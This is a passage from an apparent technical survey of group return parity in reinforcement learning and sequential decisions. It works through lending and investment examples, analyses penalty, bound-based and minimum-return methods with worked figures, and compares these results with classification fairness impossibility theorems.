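The gap closes under three assumptions: people with the same score have the same chance of success in both groups, the scores of selected people tend to rise, and there is a maximum score. Without a maximum, an 18-point gap would never close if everyone gained one point per period. The maximum lets the group that is behind catch up, as steady work does in case 1.

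The gap between two groups can widen when selecting some people is expected to be both unprofitable and harmful to them, because the investment policy never selects those people. Suppose 10 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B have a score of 0, and everyone else has a score of 60 out of 100. People who are selected always fail at a score of 0 and always succeed at any higher score. A success adds one point and earns one unit, and a failure loses one of each. The policy raises the people at 60 to 100 and leaves the others at 0. The mean scores rise from 54 and 36 to 90 and 60, so the gap widens from 18 to 30.

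This example satisfies the stated assumptions of Theorem 4 but contradicts its conclusion that the gap shrinks. The theorem would hold if, for example, the excluded people made up the same share of both groups and had the same scores. Theorem 5 avoids the problem by assuming that the expected change is positive at every score, so everyone can be helped. It also assumes that scores change only after many trials per person, which limits the effect of luck. Under these conditions, the gap eventually falls below any chosen level with no loss of utility.

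Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 periods. The investment policy reduced the gap and produced more utility than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate utility and one that forced the expected gap to zero in every period. The simulation did not meet all the conditions of Theorem 4, so the benefit may extend to cases the proofs do not cover. But equal scores at the end do not imply equal returns, because the group that started behind had lower scores along the way.

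Palit and colleagues reach a compatible result in their lending simulator, where people's willingness to apply depends on past decisions. A lender penalised for unequal mean wealth closed the wealth gap and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. A lender penalised for unequal approval rates among creditworthy applicants met its target early and then behaved like a profit-maximiser. Under the second penalty, 15 to 26 per cent of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying.

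### When a fairer policy pays for itself

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives conditions under which a fairer policy also benefits the decision-maker. It compares policies that place different weights on fairness, evaluating each on the population that results from its own decisions. A lender, for example, would just break even on some applicants from the disadvantaged group. If approving these applicants leaves them less costly to the lender next time than refusing them would, a small weight on fairness is worse than some larger one. With the larger weight, the lender's loss and the fairness measure are both no worse, and at least one is better.

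This holds when fairness means improving the disadvantaged group's position. If fairness means shrinking the difference between the groups, as it does under return parity, the policy may also refuse more people from the advantaged group. The result then holds only if the lender's gain on one group outweighs its loss on the other and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged one.

In simulations with US credit scores, the effect of giving weight to fairness depended on how fairness was measured. Repayment raised a score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and refusal lowered it by 50. When the measure was the worse-off group's refusal rate, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was worse than some larger weight. At 0.19, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the threshold for white applicants did not change. When the measure was the difference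 in refusal rates, the threshold for white applicants rose, and the lender's loss was lowest when it ignored fairness. White applicants were 88 per cent of the population, so the losses on them outweighed the gains.

The decision-maker may also benefit in ways that harm applicants. If it cares about accuracy instead of profit, approving people who then default can improve its results, because defaulting lowers their scores and makes them easier to refuse correctly next time. In a simulation where scores could only fall, accuracy improved while Black applicants became less qualified.

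Valdrighi and colleagues analyse only one round of change and leave the analysis of several rounds to future work. Their conditions therefore do not establish whether the gap between the groups eventually closes, or whether the lender's gain lasts as the population keeps changing.

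## What learning algorithms do under a parity constraint

The calculations so far assume that the decision-maker knows the model. A learning algorithm has to estimate the transitions from experience, and its decisions affect people while it is still learning. Satija and colleagues therefore want the return gap to stay within the tolerance ε in every episode of learning, where an episode is one run of the process from start to finish.

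### Starting from a policy that is already fair

They assume that the algorithm begins with a policy π₀ whose return gap is at most a known number ε₀, which must be strictly smaller than ε. This excludes cases where no policy can satisfy the constraint. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* makes this assumption for each of its tasks.

The assumption is made because an algorithm with no information about the environment and no fair policy to fall back on may break the constraint in its first episode, whatever it does. Satija and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong, and suggest that a practitioner can take any existing policy that seems fair and choose ε accordingly. An ε chosen this way may leave the constraint with no effect. In case 2 of the investment example, group A's achievable range is 6.43 to 8.18 and group B's is 0 to 4.74. Investing in everyone has a gap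 of 3.44, so it counts as fair at ε = 3.5. But it also gives both groups their highest returns, so the agency would have chosen it without a constraint.

In small models, the multi-task algorithm first estimates the transitions from its data. It then calculates each group's return twice, once after adding a bonus to every reward and once after subtracting the same amount. The bonus is large for actions the algorithm has rarely tried. The algorithm then subtracts each group's lowered return from the other group's raised return and uses the larger difference as a cautious estimate of the gap. With high probability, the true gap is no larger than this estimate.

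At first the algorithm has so little data that its cautious estimate is large for every policy, so it runs π₀. Once the estimate for π₀ falls to (ε + ε₀)/2, the algorithm picks the most promising policy among those with cautious estimates of at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ chosen in advance, no episode then breaks the constraint on any task.

This safety slows learning. Regret is the total return an algorithm loses by not following the best fair policy from the start. Over K episodes, the main term of the regret bound is proportional to √K/(ε − ε₀), so halving the margin between ε and ε₀ doubles that term. In a problem like case 2, ε₀ cannot be below 1.69, so the margin is at most 0.31 at ε = 2 and at most 0.008 at ε = 1.7. Lowering ε from 2 to 1.7 therefore makes the main term about 37 times as large.

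If the supplied π₀ is unfair, the guarantee fails without warning. When every policy's true gap exceeds ε, the cautious estimate for π₀ almost certainly stays above ε, however much data the algorithm collects. The estimate then never falls to (ε + ε₀)/2, so the algorithm runs π₀ forever and breaks the constraint in every episode.

In some models, Wen and colleagues' algorithm does not need to be given a fair policy. It explores with a policy that has the same expected reward in every state, which is fair whatever the transitions are, and later switches to the best policy for the estimated model. An equal-reward policy exists in their loan model but not in the two-state counterexample, where the two states have different rewards under every action. The guarantee also requires many episodes of exploration. For a model with five states, two actions, ten periods per episode and rewards of at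 most 1, their formula gives about 970 million episodes for a tolerance of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure. This assumes that the exploring policy spends at least 5 per cent of its time on each state-action pair. Far fewer episodes may be enough in practice, but the proof does not guarantee this.

### Experiments with several tasks

*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* tests its small-model algorithm on the seven-state swimming problem. One task rewards reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewards swimming rightwards past the third state. An earlier algorithm that enforced fairness only on the first task left a large gap between groups on the second, even though the tasks are similar. The new algorithm kept the gap small on both.

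The proofs do not cover large problems. For these, the paper uses a penalty-based method and tests it on simulated robots that learn to run forwards and backwards. The "groups" are robots with different bodies or surroundings. For comparison, the single-task method alternated its constraint between the two tasks. The table gives the larger of the two tasks' return gaps:

| Groups | Single-task method | Multi-task method | Reduction |
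|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and humanoid | 406 | 336 | 17% |
| Hopper and humanoid | 469 | 238 | 49% |
| Hopper and half-cheetah in 1.5 times normal gravity | 856 | 589 | 31% |
| Standard half-cheetah and one in 1.5 times normal gravity | 310 | 219 | 29% |
| Standard half-cheetah and one with feet twice as large | 392 | 166 | 58% |
| Hopper and half-cheetah with 30 times normal friction | 805 | 488 | 39% |

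The multi-task method did better every time, but large gaps remained. The experiment does not include the range of returns each robot could achieve, so it does not show whether smaller gaps were possible. Each robot had its own policy and could presumably have run more slowly, so the ranges probably overlap. If so, the optimisation rather than the environment caused the remaining gaps.

### A penalty on the gap when parity is impossible

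A penalty method needs no fair policy to start from, so it can run even when parity is impossible. It subtracts ν × (gap − ε) from the objective, where the weight ν is called a dual variable or Lagrange multiplier. After each round it updates the weight with a step size η:

ν ← max(0, ν + η × (gap − ε))

The weight rises when the gap exceeds ε and falls when the gap is smaller. If the smallest possible gap G exceeds ε, every policy breaks the constraint by at least G − ε. The weight then rises by at least η × (G − ε) in every round, without limit.

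Take case 2 with ε = 0.5 and η = 0.1, and suppose the agency maximises the sum of the two groups' returns. Group A is ahead under every policy, so the penalised objective is

(1 − ν) J_A + (1 + ν) J_B + νε

Group B's return always counts positively, so the agency always invests in group B. Group A's return counts positively while ν is below 1 and negatively once ν is above 1:

| Weight ν | Investment in A | Return of A | Return of B | Gap | Rise in ν per round |
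|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | always | 8.18 | 4.74 | 3.44 | 0.294 |
| Above 1 | never | 6.43 | 4.74 | 1.69 | 0.119 |

If the weight starts at 0, it passes 1 after four rounds, and from then on the agency never invests in group A. Group A loses 1.75 and group B gains nothing. The remaining gap of 1.69 is more than three times the tolerance. The weight keeps rising and reaches about 12.6 after 100 rounds, but the policy no longer changes. A tolerance of 0 or 1 would lead to the same policy.

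In other models too, the gap of the policy that maximises the penalised objective approaches G, the smallest achievable gap, as the penalty weight ν grows. That policy's gap is at most G + W/ν, where W is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of the original objective. If its gap were larger, switching to a policy with gap G would reduce the penalty by more than W and the original objective by at most W, so the penalised objective would increase.

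In case 1, where parity is possible, the weight stays near 1. When it is above 1, the agency gives both groups 4.74, and the weight falls by 0.05 per round. When it is below 1, the agency invests in everyone, and the weight rises by 0.294 per round. In the long run, about 15 per cent of rounds have a gap of 3.44 and the rest have none, so the average gap equals the tolerance of 0.5.

A weight that never stops rising is therefore a sign that parity may be impossible. It is proof only if the algorithm finds the best policy in each round, because a neural network that fails to find an existing fair policy can produce the same pattern.

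Many implementations also cap the weight, including the one for robots in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. When parity is impossible, the result may depend on the cap. In case 2, the agency keeps investing in everyone if the cap is 0.9, but stops investing in group A if the cap is 2.

### Errors in the measured gap

A penalty is based on the measured gap, which may be wrong. For example, if the reward depends on whether a person can repay, a lender cannot observe the reward for people it refuses. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a gap of zero among accepted people does not imply the same for the whole population. If fairness means equal approval rates among people able to repay, the gap measured among accepted people is zero under every policy, because their approval rate is 100% in both groups.

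A lender can instead predict the missing outcomes. For the difference in qualification rates, the result is

measured gap = true gap + r_A e_A − r_B e_B

where both gaps are group A's rate minus group B's, r is a group's refusal rate, and e is the average overestimate of qualification among those refused. Suppose 70 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B are qualified. If the lender refuses half of group B and overestimates their qualification by 40 percentage points, while its predictions for group A are correct on average, the measured gap is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. A penalty would then have no effect, although the true gap is 20 percentage points.

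Keeping both the measured gap and the net prediction error within ω/2 is enough to keep the true gap within a tolerance ω. Valdrighi and colleagues base an algorithm on this condition. In partly simulated environments, it was about as fair as an algorithm that could see every outcome. The problem of unseen outcomes does not arise when the reward is the loan offer itself, since the lender knows whom it has approved.

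### An upper bound on the gap

Chi and colleagues try to reduce the gap indirectly, through the three-term bound mentioned earlier, which is their Theorem 3.1. To derive it, let d_g(s) be the discounted share of time that group g spends in state s, so that ρ_g(s,a) = d_g(s) π_g(a|s). Then (1−γ)(J_A − J_B) is the sum of three parts:

- rewards: Σ [r_A(s,a) − r_B(s,a)] ρ_A(s,a)
- policies: Σ r_B(s,a) d_A(s) [π_A(a|s) − π_B(a|s)]
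- states visited: Σ r̄_B(s) [d_A(s) − d_B(s)]

Here r̄_B(s) is group B's average reward in state s under its own policy. If we multiply out the brackets, everything cancels except Σ r_A ρ_A − Σ r_B ρ_B.

This equation is exact. The theorem then replaces each part with a limit on its size:

gap ≤ 1/(1−γ) × (largest reward difference + R × policy difference + D_F)

R is the largest absolute value of any reward. The policy difference in a state is Σₐ |π_A(a|s) − π_B(a|s)|, and the bound uses its average over the states that group A visits. Swapping the groups gives a version that averages over group B's states, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two averages. F can be any class of functions of the state that includes both groups' average rewards. D_F is the largest difference, across all functions in F, between a function's average over group A's states and its average over group B's.

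In the two-state counterexample, suppose both groups use the same policy. They also have the same reward function, so the reward and policy terms of the bound are zero. Group A is always in s₁, where the reward is c(1−γ), and group B is always in s₂, where the reward is 0. If F contains only the reward function, D_F = c(1−γ) and the bound is c, which equals the gap. If F contains every function with values between −c(1−γ) and c(1−γ), D_F is twice as large and the bound is 2c.

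In the remark after the theorem, Chi and colleagues simplify the bound for groups with the same rewards and policy to "gap ≤ D_F", omitting the factor 1/(1−γ). The simplified bound is false: with c = 10, γ = 0.9 and only the reward function in F, D_F is 1 and the gap is 10. They omit the factor again after a second theorem, which compares occupancy measures directly. The factor is constant, so omitting it does not affect which policy has the smallest D_F. But anyone who used D_F as a limit on the gap could underestimate it by a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9, or 100 at γ = 0.99.

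Even the correct bound cannot prove that a gap is unavoidable, because it is an upper bound and can be large when there is no gap. Suppose both states in the counterexample give a reward of 1 per period. Both groups then have a return of 10 under every policy. They still never share a state, so if F contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, the bound is at least 20 under every policy. Proving that a gap is unavoidable requires a lower limit on the gap that holds under every policy, such as m_A − M_B.

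The bound can also be large because the two groups' policies differ. In case 1 at parity, the agency invests with probability 1 in group B and 0.2 in group A. The policy difference in the bad state is therefore 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and both groups spend 52.6 per cent of their discounted time in that state. Even if F contains only the reward function, the bound is 10 × 0.526 × 1.6, or 8.42.

### Aligning the states that groups visit

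Theorem 3.1 suggests making the groups visit similar states. Chi and colleagues start from a deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts the return from each possible action. Each group has its own feature extractor, a smaller network that turns a state into a list of numbers called features, and the groups share the rest of the network. Training alternates between improving the predictions and adjusting the extractors so that the two groups' features have similar distributions. Each such adjustment changes only the extractor of the group with the higher return, to do less harm to the group with the lower return.

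They call the result a shared policy, but two people with identical histories can receive different recommendations because the extractors differ. The method also aligns features rather than states. In the two-state counterexample, the extractors could map s₁ for group A and s₂ for group B to the same features. The measured distance would then be zero, even though the return gap was still c. Training for accurate predictions works against this, because the network must predict a return of c for one group and 0 for the other. Even so, a small distance between features does not guarantee a small return gap.

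The experiments, published in 2022, used two collections of ratings. MovieLens has a million ratings of about 4,000 films by 6,000 users, and Book-Crossing has over a million ratings of about 271,000 books. Chi and colleagues filled in missing ratings statistically and used the results to simulate users. The system recommended 32 different items to each user. The groups were either men and women or younger and older users. To imitate an unequal user base, the researchers kept only a tenth of one group's data. They trained on 80 per cent of the users and tested on the rest.

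The experiments compared the ordinary Q-network with two versions of the alignment method that differ in how they measure the distance between feature distributions. More frequent alignment reduced the return gap in all three settings (gender and age for films, age for books) but also lowered the overall return. The abstract describes the method as closing the gap "while maintaining the performance of policies", which is more favourable than the results. The results are presented only as curves, averaged over five random seeds.

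These experiments probably did not test the case where no policy can equalise expected returns. The system could recommend items that either group liked or disliked, so the groups' ranges of achievable expected returns almost certainly overlapped.

Chi and colleagues also tried constrained policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps that should each respect the constraint. They left out the results because training did not converge. They suspected this was because the method is designed for constraints that depend only on the state and action, whereas the return gap keeps changing as both groups learn. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* later adapted a related method by updating one group at a time, so the 2022 failure does not show that constrained methods are unsuitable for parity.

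### A simulated lender that could reach parity

In the loan simulation of Wen and colleagues, Theorem 2.7 guarantees that a fair policy exists. Their algorithm draws a batch of candidate policies at random, estimates the bank's reward and the gap between groups for each, and shifts the next batch towards the best candidates. If enough candidates have a gap within the tolerance, it ranks those candidates by reward. Otherwise it keeps the candidates with the smallest gaps. If no policy could meet the tolerance, the algorithm would keep selecting for a smaller gap, much like a penalty method with a large weight.

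The table sets the results given earlier, for a tolerance of 0.1, beside those of a constraint that ignores later effects:

| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that ignores the effects of decisions on later states | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint on the whole process | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same approval probability for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

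The two columns use different scales, since the bank's reward is a discounted total while the gap is a discounted average per period. A gap of 0.42 means that the discounted share of time in which applicants received loan offers was 42 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants.

The bank lost slightly less when the policy ignored later effects than under the full constraint, but the policy did not keep the gap between groups within the tolerance. Wen and colleagues also tried the narrower constraint of equal opportunity, which compares only qualified applicants. The gap fell from 0.37 to 0.10 with no visible loss to the bank. The bank might lose more with other values for the parameters they set by hand, such as the harm a refusal does to an applicant.

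### A minimum return for every group

A parity penalty can lower group A's return because it penalises the difference between the groups' returns. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* instead guarantees each group a minimum return and maximises the total reward subject to that guarantee. If rewards are never negative, a minimum of 0 is always achievable.

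A higher minimum, such as 6, is impossible in case 2 because no policy gives group B more than 4.74. If the agency maximises the sum of the returns and penalises any shortfall below 6, the penalty only adds weight to group B's return, since group A is above 6 under every policy. The agency then invests in everyone, and the returns are 8.18 for group A and 4.74 for group B. Group B receives as much as it does under the parity penalty, and group A receives 1.75 more.

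The decision-maker can also maximise the lowest group return, a problem that always has a solution. The paper claims that every group then has a higher return than under any policy that equalises returns, but the correct claim is "at least as high". If some policy gives every group a return of c, maximising the lowest return gives every group at least c, and some groups may receive exactly c. In case 1, group B receives 4.74 whether the goal is to equalise returns or to maximise the lowest one.

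The paper's experiments use an algorithm, FairFictRL, that works as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator puts a fixed weight on the reward of the group furthest below the minimum. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reweighted rewards. Each responds to the average of the other's past choices. The game converges to a solution, though it can be extremely slow in the worst case. The paper gives two other algorithms that have better guarantees and can handle very large numbers of overlapping groups, such as every combination of race, gender and income.

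FairFictRL produces a random draw among policies. The average over the draw can meet the minimum even if individual policies miss it badly, just as the average gap in case 1 met the tolerance although some rounds had a gap of 3.44. The paper addresses this by counting only shortfalls, so a surplus under one policy cannot offset a shortfall under another.

In the test problem, described earlier, one agent divides its time between three groups. The groups are sets of places in a small network with few, more and many connections, and each period the agent spends in a group's places earns that group 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. All three groups reached the guaranteed minimum of 0.04 per period after a few rounds.

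If we ignore travel time, earning the guaranteed 0.04 for each group takes 40, 20 and 13.3 per cent of the agent's time. If the agent spends the remaining 26.7 per cent on the best-connected group, the total is 0.20 per period, compared with 0.30 without the guarantee. The highest minimum that all three groups can have is 1/(10 + 5 + 3.33), or about 0.055, at which the groups are equal and the total is about 0.16.

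### Changing the rewards and observations

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, leave the learning algorithm alone and change the problem it receives. A bisimulation metric is a distance between states that is small if the states give similar rewards and lead to similar future states:

distance = reward difference + γ × distance between the next states

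If the next states are random, the second term compares their probability distributions. The difference in expected return between two states cannot exceed this distance. Like Chi and colleagues, they try to reduce this upper bound.

The method adds a learned, group-specific correction to the reward the algorithm receives. It can also change how the algorithm's observations evolve, for example by raising a disadvantaged borrower's recorded credit score more after a repayment. The rules governing true credit scores and repayment probabilities stay the same. An ordinary learning algorithm then maximises the corrected reward. The approach resembles regulation that changes a bank's incentives and leaves the bank to maximise its profit.

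Maximising reward in the modified problem does not in general satisfy the fairness constraint in the original one, as the two-state counterexample shows, although Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues state that it does. The distance x between s₁ and s₂ satisfies x = c(1−γ) + γx, so x = c, which equals the return gap. If the method adds c(1−γ) per period to the reward the algorithm uses for group B, the distance in the modified problem falls to zero. Group B's true return is still 0, because its members never receive the correction.

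The method changed outcomes considerably in simulations where decisions affect people. The table gives results, averaged over ten training runs, for a lender that made 10,000 decisions. Recall is the share of applicants able to repay who received a loan, and the credit gap is the distance between the groups' final score distributions.

| Method | Lender's return | Credit gap | Recall, advantaged group | Recall, disadvantaged group |
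|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 3,869 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Penalty on the return gap | 3,440 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Corrected rewards | 3,568 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corrected rewards and observations | 3,583 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The full method reduced the lender's return by about 7 per cent, less than the penalty did. Correcting the rewards alone worked equally well, so the changes to observations added little. None of these metrics is the return gap, and a large credit gap remained even when recall was equal. Recall also doesn't count loans to people who default, so a lender that approved everyone would have a recall of 1.00 for both groups.

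In a second version of the simulation, repayment also depended on a hidden trait of the applicant. The full method raised the disadvantaged group's recall from 0.35 to 1.00, and the lender's return rose slightly, from 2,013 to 2,116.

In a college admissions simulation, applicants could pay to raise their test scores, and disadvantaged applicants had less money to do so. Besides correcting the rewards, the full method could lower the price of a higher score for disadvantaged applicants, which Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare to subsidised education. It closed a recall gap of 0.78 with almost no loss of accuracy for the college, and the average cost that disadvantaged applicants paid to gain admission fell from 1.83 to 1.18. Correcting the rewards alone reduced that cost about as much, to 1.16.

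## What the impossibility implies for making outcomes equal

The impossibility result compares policies while circumstances stay the same, so the fact that no policy can equalise the groups' returns does not imply that nobody can make their outcomes equal. For example, a college that subsidises test preparation changes applicants' circumstances as well as its own admissions.

### From the theorem to practice

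Chi and colleagues prove only that parity is impossible for some pairs of groups. To apply this to a particular lender or agency, an analyst must calculate the groups' achievable ranges and find that they do not overlap. The conclusion that the agency cannot make the groups' outcomes equal then needs four premises:

- The return measures what matters to the people affected.
- The model includes every action the agency could take.
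- The model describes both groups correctly, and their starting distributions, transitions and rewards will not change.
- Only exact equality counts.

The reward determines whether the return measures what matters. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, let a person's utility depend on both the decision and the outcome the decision-maker was trying to predict. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to someone who repays it and −1 to someone who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0. If 90 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B would repay, a loan is worth 0.8 on average to members of group A and 0.2 to members of group B. A lender that approves everyone offers loans to both groups at the same rate but leaves a gap of 0.6 in average utility.

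*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) also counts the baseline utility that people have if the decision-maker rejects them. If this baseline is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and the lender cannot tell who will repay, then group A's utility lies between 1 and 1.8 and group B's between 0 and 0.2, so no lending policy can equalise them.

Baumann and colleagues also ask whom to compare, since need or merit may give people different claims to a benefit. Suppose 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B need treatment, and a clinic treats all of them. If each treatment is worth 1, the average benefit is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Return parity fails, although people with the same need receive the same benefit.

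The impossibility holds only for the actions in the model. Adding an action can remove an impossibility but never create one, because every old policy remains available and so the smallest possible gap cannot grow. In case 2 of the investment example, group A's return is at least 6.43 and group B's at most 4.74. If the agency could also offer subsidised jobs that raised group B's chance of steady work to 0.3 per period, group B's highest return would be 7.30 and equal returns would be possible. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) observe that developers who enforce fairness usually work with the data at hand and rarely consider measures outside the model, such as paying for more cancer screening.

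The model of the groups may also be wrong. Parity is impossible in case 2 because group A's chance of rising without investment, 0.2, exceeds group B's chance with investment, 0.1. If the agency estimated each rate from 50 observations, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.04 to 0.24, so the data would not rule out parity. With 400 observations per rate, the interval would be 0.05 to 0.15. An agency that has never invested in group B has no data on the upper end of that group's range.

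If equality need not be exact, the conclusion depends on how large a difference is tolerated. In case 2, the smallest possible gap is 1.69, which means that group B spends 17 percentage points less of its discounted time in steady work than group A. The groups count as equal under a tolerance of 20 points but not under one of 10.

A sceptic might complain that the two-state counterexample, where actions do nothing, is too artificial to matter. It still refutes the claim that parity is always possible, and less artificial cases resemble it. Suppose the decision-maker can move members of group B into the good state with probability η per period, while group A always stays there. At γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the smallest possible gap is 1/(0.1 + 0.9η):

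| η | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.17 |
| 0.1 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 1 |

A decision-maker with a little influence is therefore in almost the same position as one with none. Whether any actual lender has so little influence is an empirical question.

### Unavoidable gaps and discrimination

In the two-state counterexample, a decision-maker who treats both groups identically leaves a gap of c. So does one who rejects every application from group B, because the applications do not affect the reward. The gap is therefore no evidence of whether a policy discriminates, and an investigator would have to look at how the policy treats people.

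When actions do affect returns, part of a gap may be avoidable. In case 2, an agency that invests only in group A produces a gap of 8.18, of which 6.49 is avoidable. If it invests in everyone, the gap is 3.44, and the agency could avoid 1.75 of that only by withdrawing help from group A. Few people would call it discriminatory for not doing so.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, point out that a discrimination lawsuit may depend on whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. This question has an answer even when equality is impossible. Suppose the agency in case 2 wants to maximise the two groups' total return. Investing only in group A gives a total of 8.18, while investing in everyone gives 12.92 and a smaller gap between the groups. The agency therefore can't defend the first policy on the grounds that parity is impossible.

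Wilms and Heitz prove that, for single yes-or-no decisions, the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's goal and fairness come from group-specific cut-offs on the predicted chance of success. If fairness is judged by how decisions affect people, some of these cut-offs may be upper limits, which favour people less likely to succeed. Narrowing the gap between groups can therefore make treatment within a group look arbitrary.

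An unavoidable gap does not justify the environment that produces it either. The impossibility limits what one decision-maker can achieve through its own actions, but other people may control the starting positions and transitions. In the closed pension scheme described earlier, the administrators cannot equalise the groups' pensions. If the employer excluded group B out of racism, the gap still results from an injustice, and the employer could compensate group B from outside the scheme.

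### Comparison with classification theorems

The best-known impossibility theorems about algorithmic fairness concern predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores such as the estimated probability that a defendant will reoffend. They examine three criteria:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
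- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, which here means the share of people who reoffend. To see why, let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

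px + (1−p)y = p, or (1−p)y = p(1−x)

If y = 0, then x = 1 and prediction is perfect. Otherwise p/(1−p) = y/(1−x). Under the two balance conditions, both groups have the same x and y, so they must also have the same p.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar conflict for classifications into high and low risk. Let PPV be the share of high-risk people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low-risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates as high-risk. Then

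FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FNR and FPR. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that the news organisation ProPublica had accused of bias against Black defendants. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If, for illustration, the PPV were 0.6 and the FNR 0.3 in both groups, the FPR would be 49 per cent for Black defendants and 30 per cent for white defendants.

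Each of these criteria is easy to satisfy alone. Giving everyone the same score satisfies both balance conditions, and giving everyone their group's base rate satisfies calibration. A decision-maker can therefore respond to the conflict by choosing which criterion matters most. Return parity, however, can be impossible even when it is the only criterion. This is because designers can set risk scores as they like, but returns also depend on an environment that they may be unable to change.

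The classification theorems apply much more widely, however. They cover almost every practical case, because they hold whenever two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect. Return parity under group-specific policies is impossible only when the groups' ranges of achievable returns do not overlap. Loosening the standard slightly does not remove either impossibility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that satisfying all three criteria even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

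### When people respond to decisions

The exception for equal base rates matters if decisions can change the base rates. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, study an employer whose hiring rule gives workers a reason to acquire skills. The researchers want the groups to become equally productive in the long run and to receive equal treatment, including equal hiring rates and error rates.

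In one model, the employer sees a single assessment of each worker and hires everyone who scores above a threshold. The groups differ either in their starting skills or in the cost of improving them. By Theorem 3.2, a threshold that ignores group membership cannot make the groups equally productive, but any policy with equal error rates must ignore group membership. The employer therefore cannot equalise both productivity and error rates.

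With several features for each worker, both aims are achievable under the conditions of Theorem 3.7. Workers can improve some of these features but not others. The weights on the improvable features affect how much each group invests in its skills. The employer can use the weights on the other features to adjust error rates without changing anyone's behaviour. The proof assumes normally distributed features, quadratic costs, only one kind of disadvantage and enough features of both kinds. As with adding actions to an MDP, a richer set of policies removes the impossibility. But Somerstep and colleagues consider only the long-run state, not a group's losses while it catches up.

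Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let an institution vary the stakes, meaning how much a favourable decision is worth to each group. People choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax rule, and a person complies if the personal cost is at most

stakes × (chance of a favourable decision after complying − chance without complying)

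The institution first equalises these chances across groups by adding randomness to its decisions. It then sets the stakes so that the same share of each group complies. With equal base rates, the classification conflict disappears. Penn and Patty give three examples, in which costs follow normal distributions and group A is the group more willing to comply without incentives:

| Mean cost (standard deviation), A | Mean cost (standard deviation), B | Comply without incentives, A and B | Stakes | Comply afterwards, A and B |
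|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | zero for A, positive for B | 50% and 50% |
| 0 (2) | 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | equal and positive | 84% and 84% |
| −1 (1) | 0 (2) | 84% and 50% | equal and negative | 16% and 16% |

In the example where costs have a mean of 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with the same standard deviation, equal stakes cannot produce equal compliance because costs are higher throughout group B. Equal compliance therefore requires the same decision to have different consequences for the two groups.

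Groups can also have equal statistics but very unequal returns. In that example, suppose the chance of a favourable decision is 0.75 for people who comply and 0.5 for those who don't. Penn and Patty's solution makes the decision worth 0 to group A and 4 to group B. After subtracting the cost of complying, average utility is 0.40 in group A and 2.40 in group B. If the decision were worth 4 to everyone, the averages would be 3.08 and 2.40, so the solution lowers group A's average by 2.68 and leaves group B's unchanged. Stakes of 4 for group A and 8 for group B would also equalise compliance, but group B's average utility would still be 2 higher than group A's.

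### The levelling-down objection

Exact parity in case 1 of the investment example also lowers group A's return from 8.18 to 4.74 without raising group B's. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, used this kind of levelling down to challenge egalitarianism. Lang's *Levelling down revisited* explains that the objection targets telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Telic egalitarians seem committed to saying that levelling down makes things better in one way, because it removes something bad in itself, even though it is better for nobody.

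Many egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down can be worse overall because it reduces welfare, even though it increases equality. Parfit (2012) argues that this reply is not enough, because a moral theory must also be plausible about which facts can make an outcome better or worse. The disputed claim is that levelling down improves an outcome in any respect.

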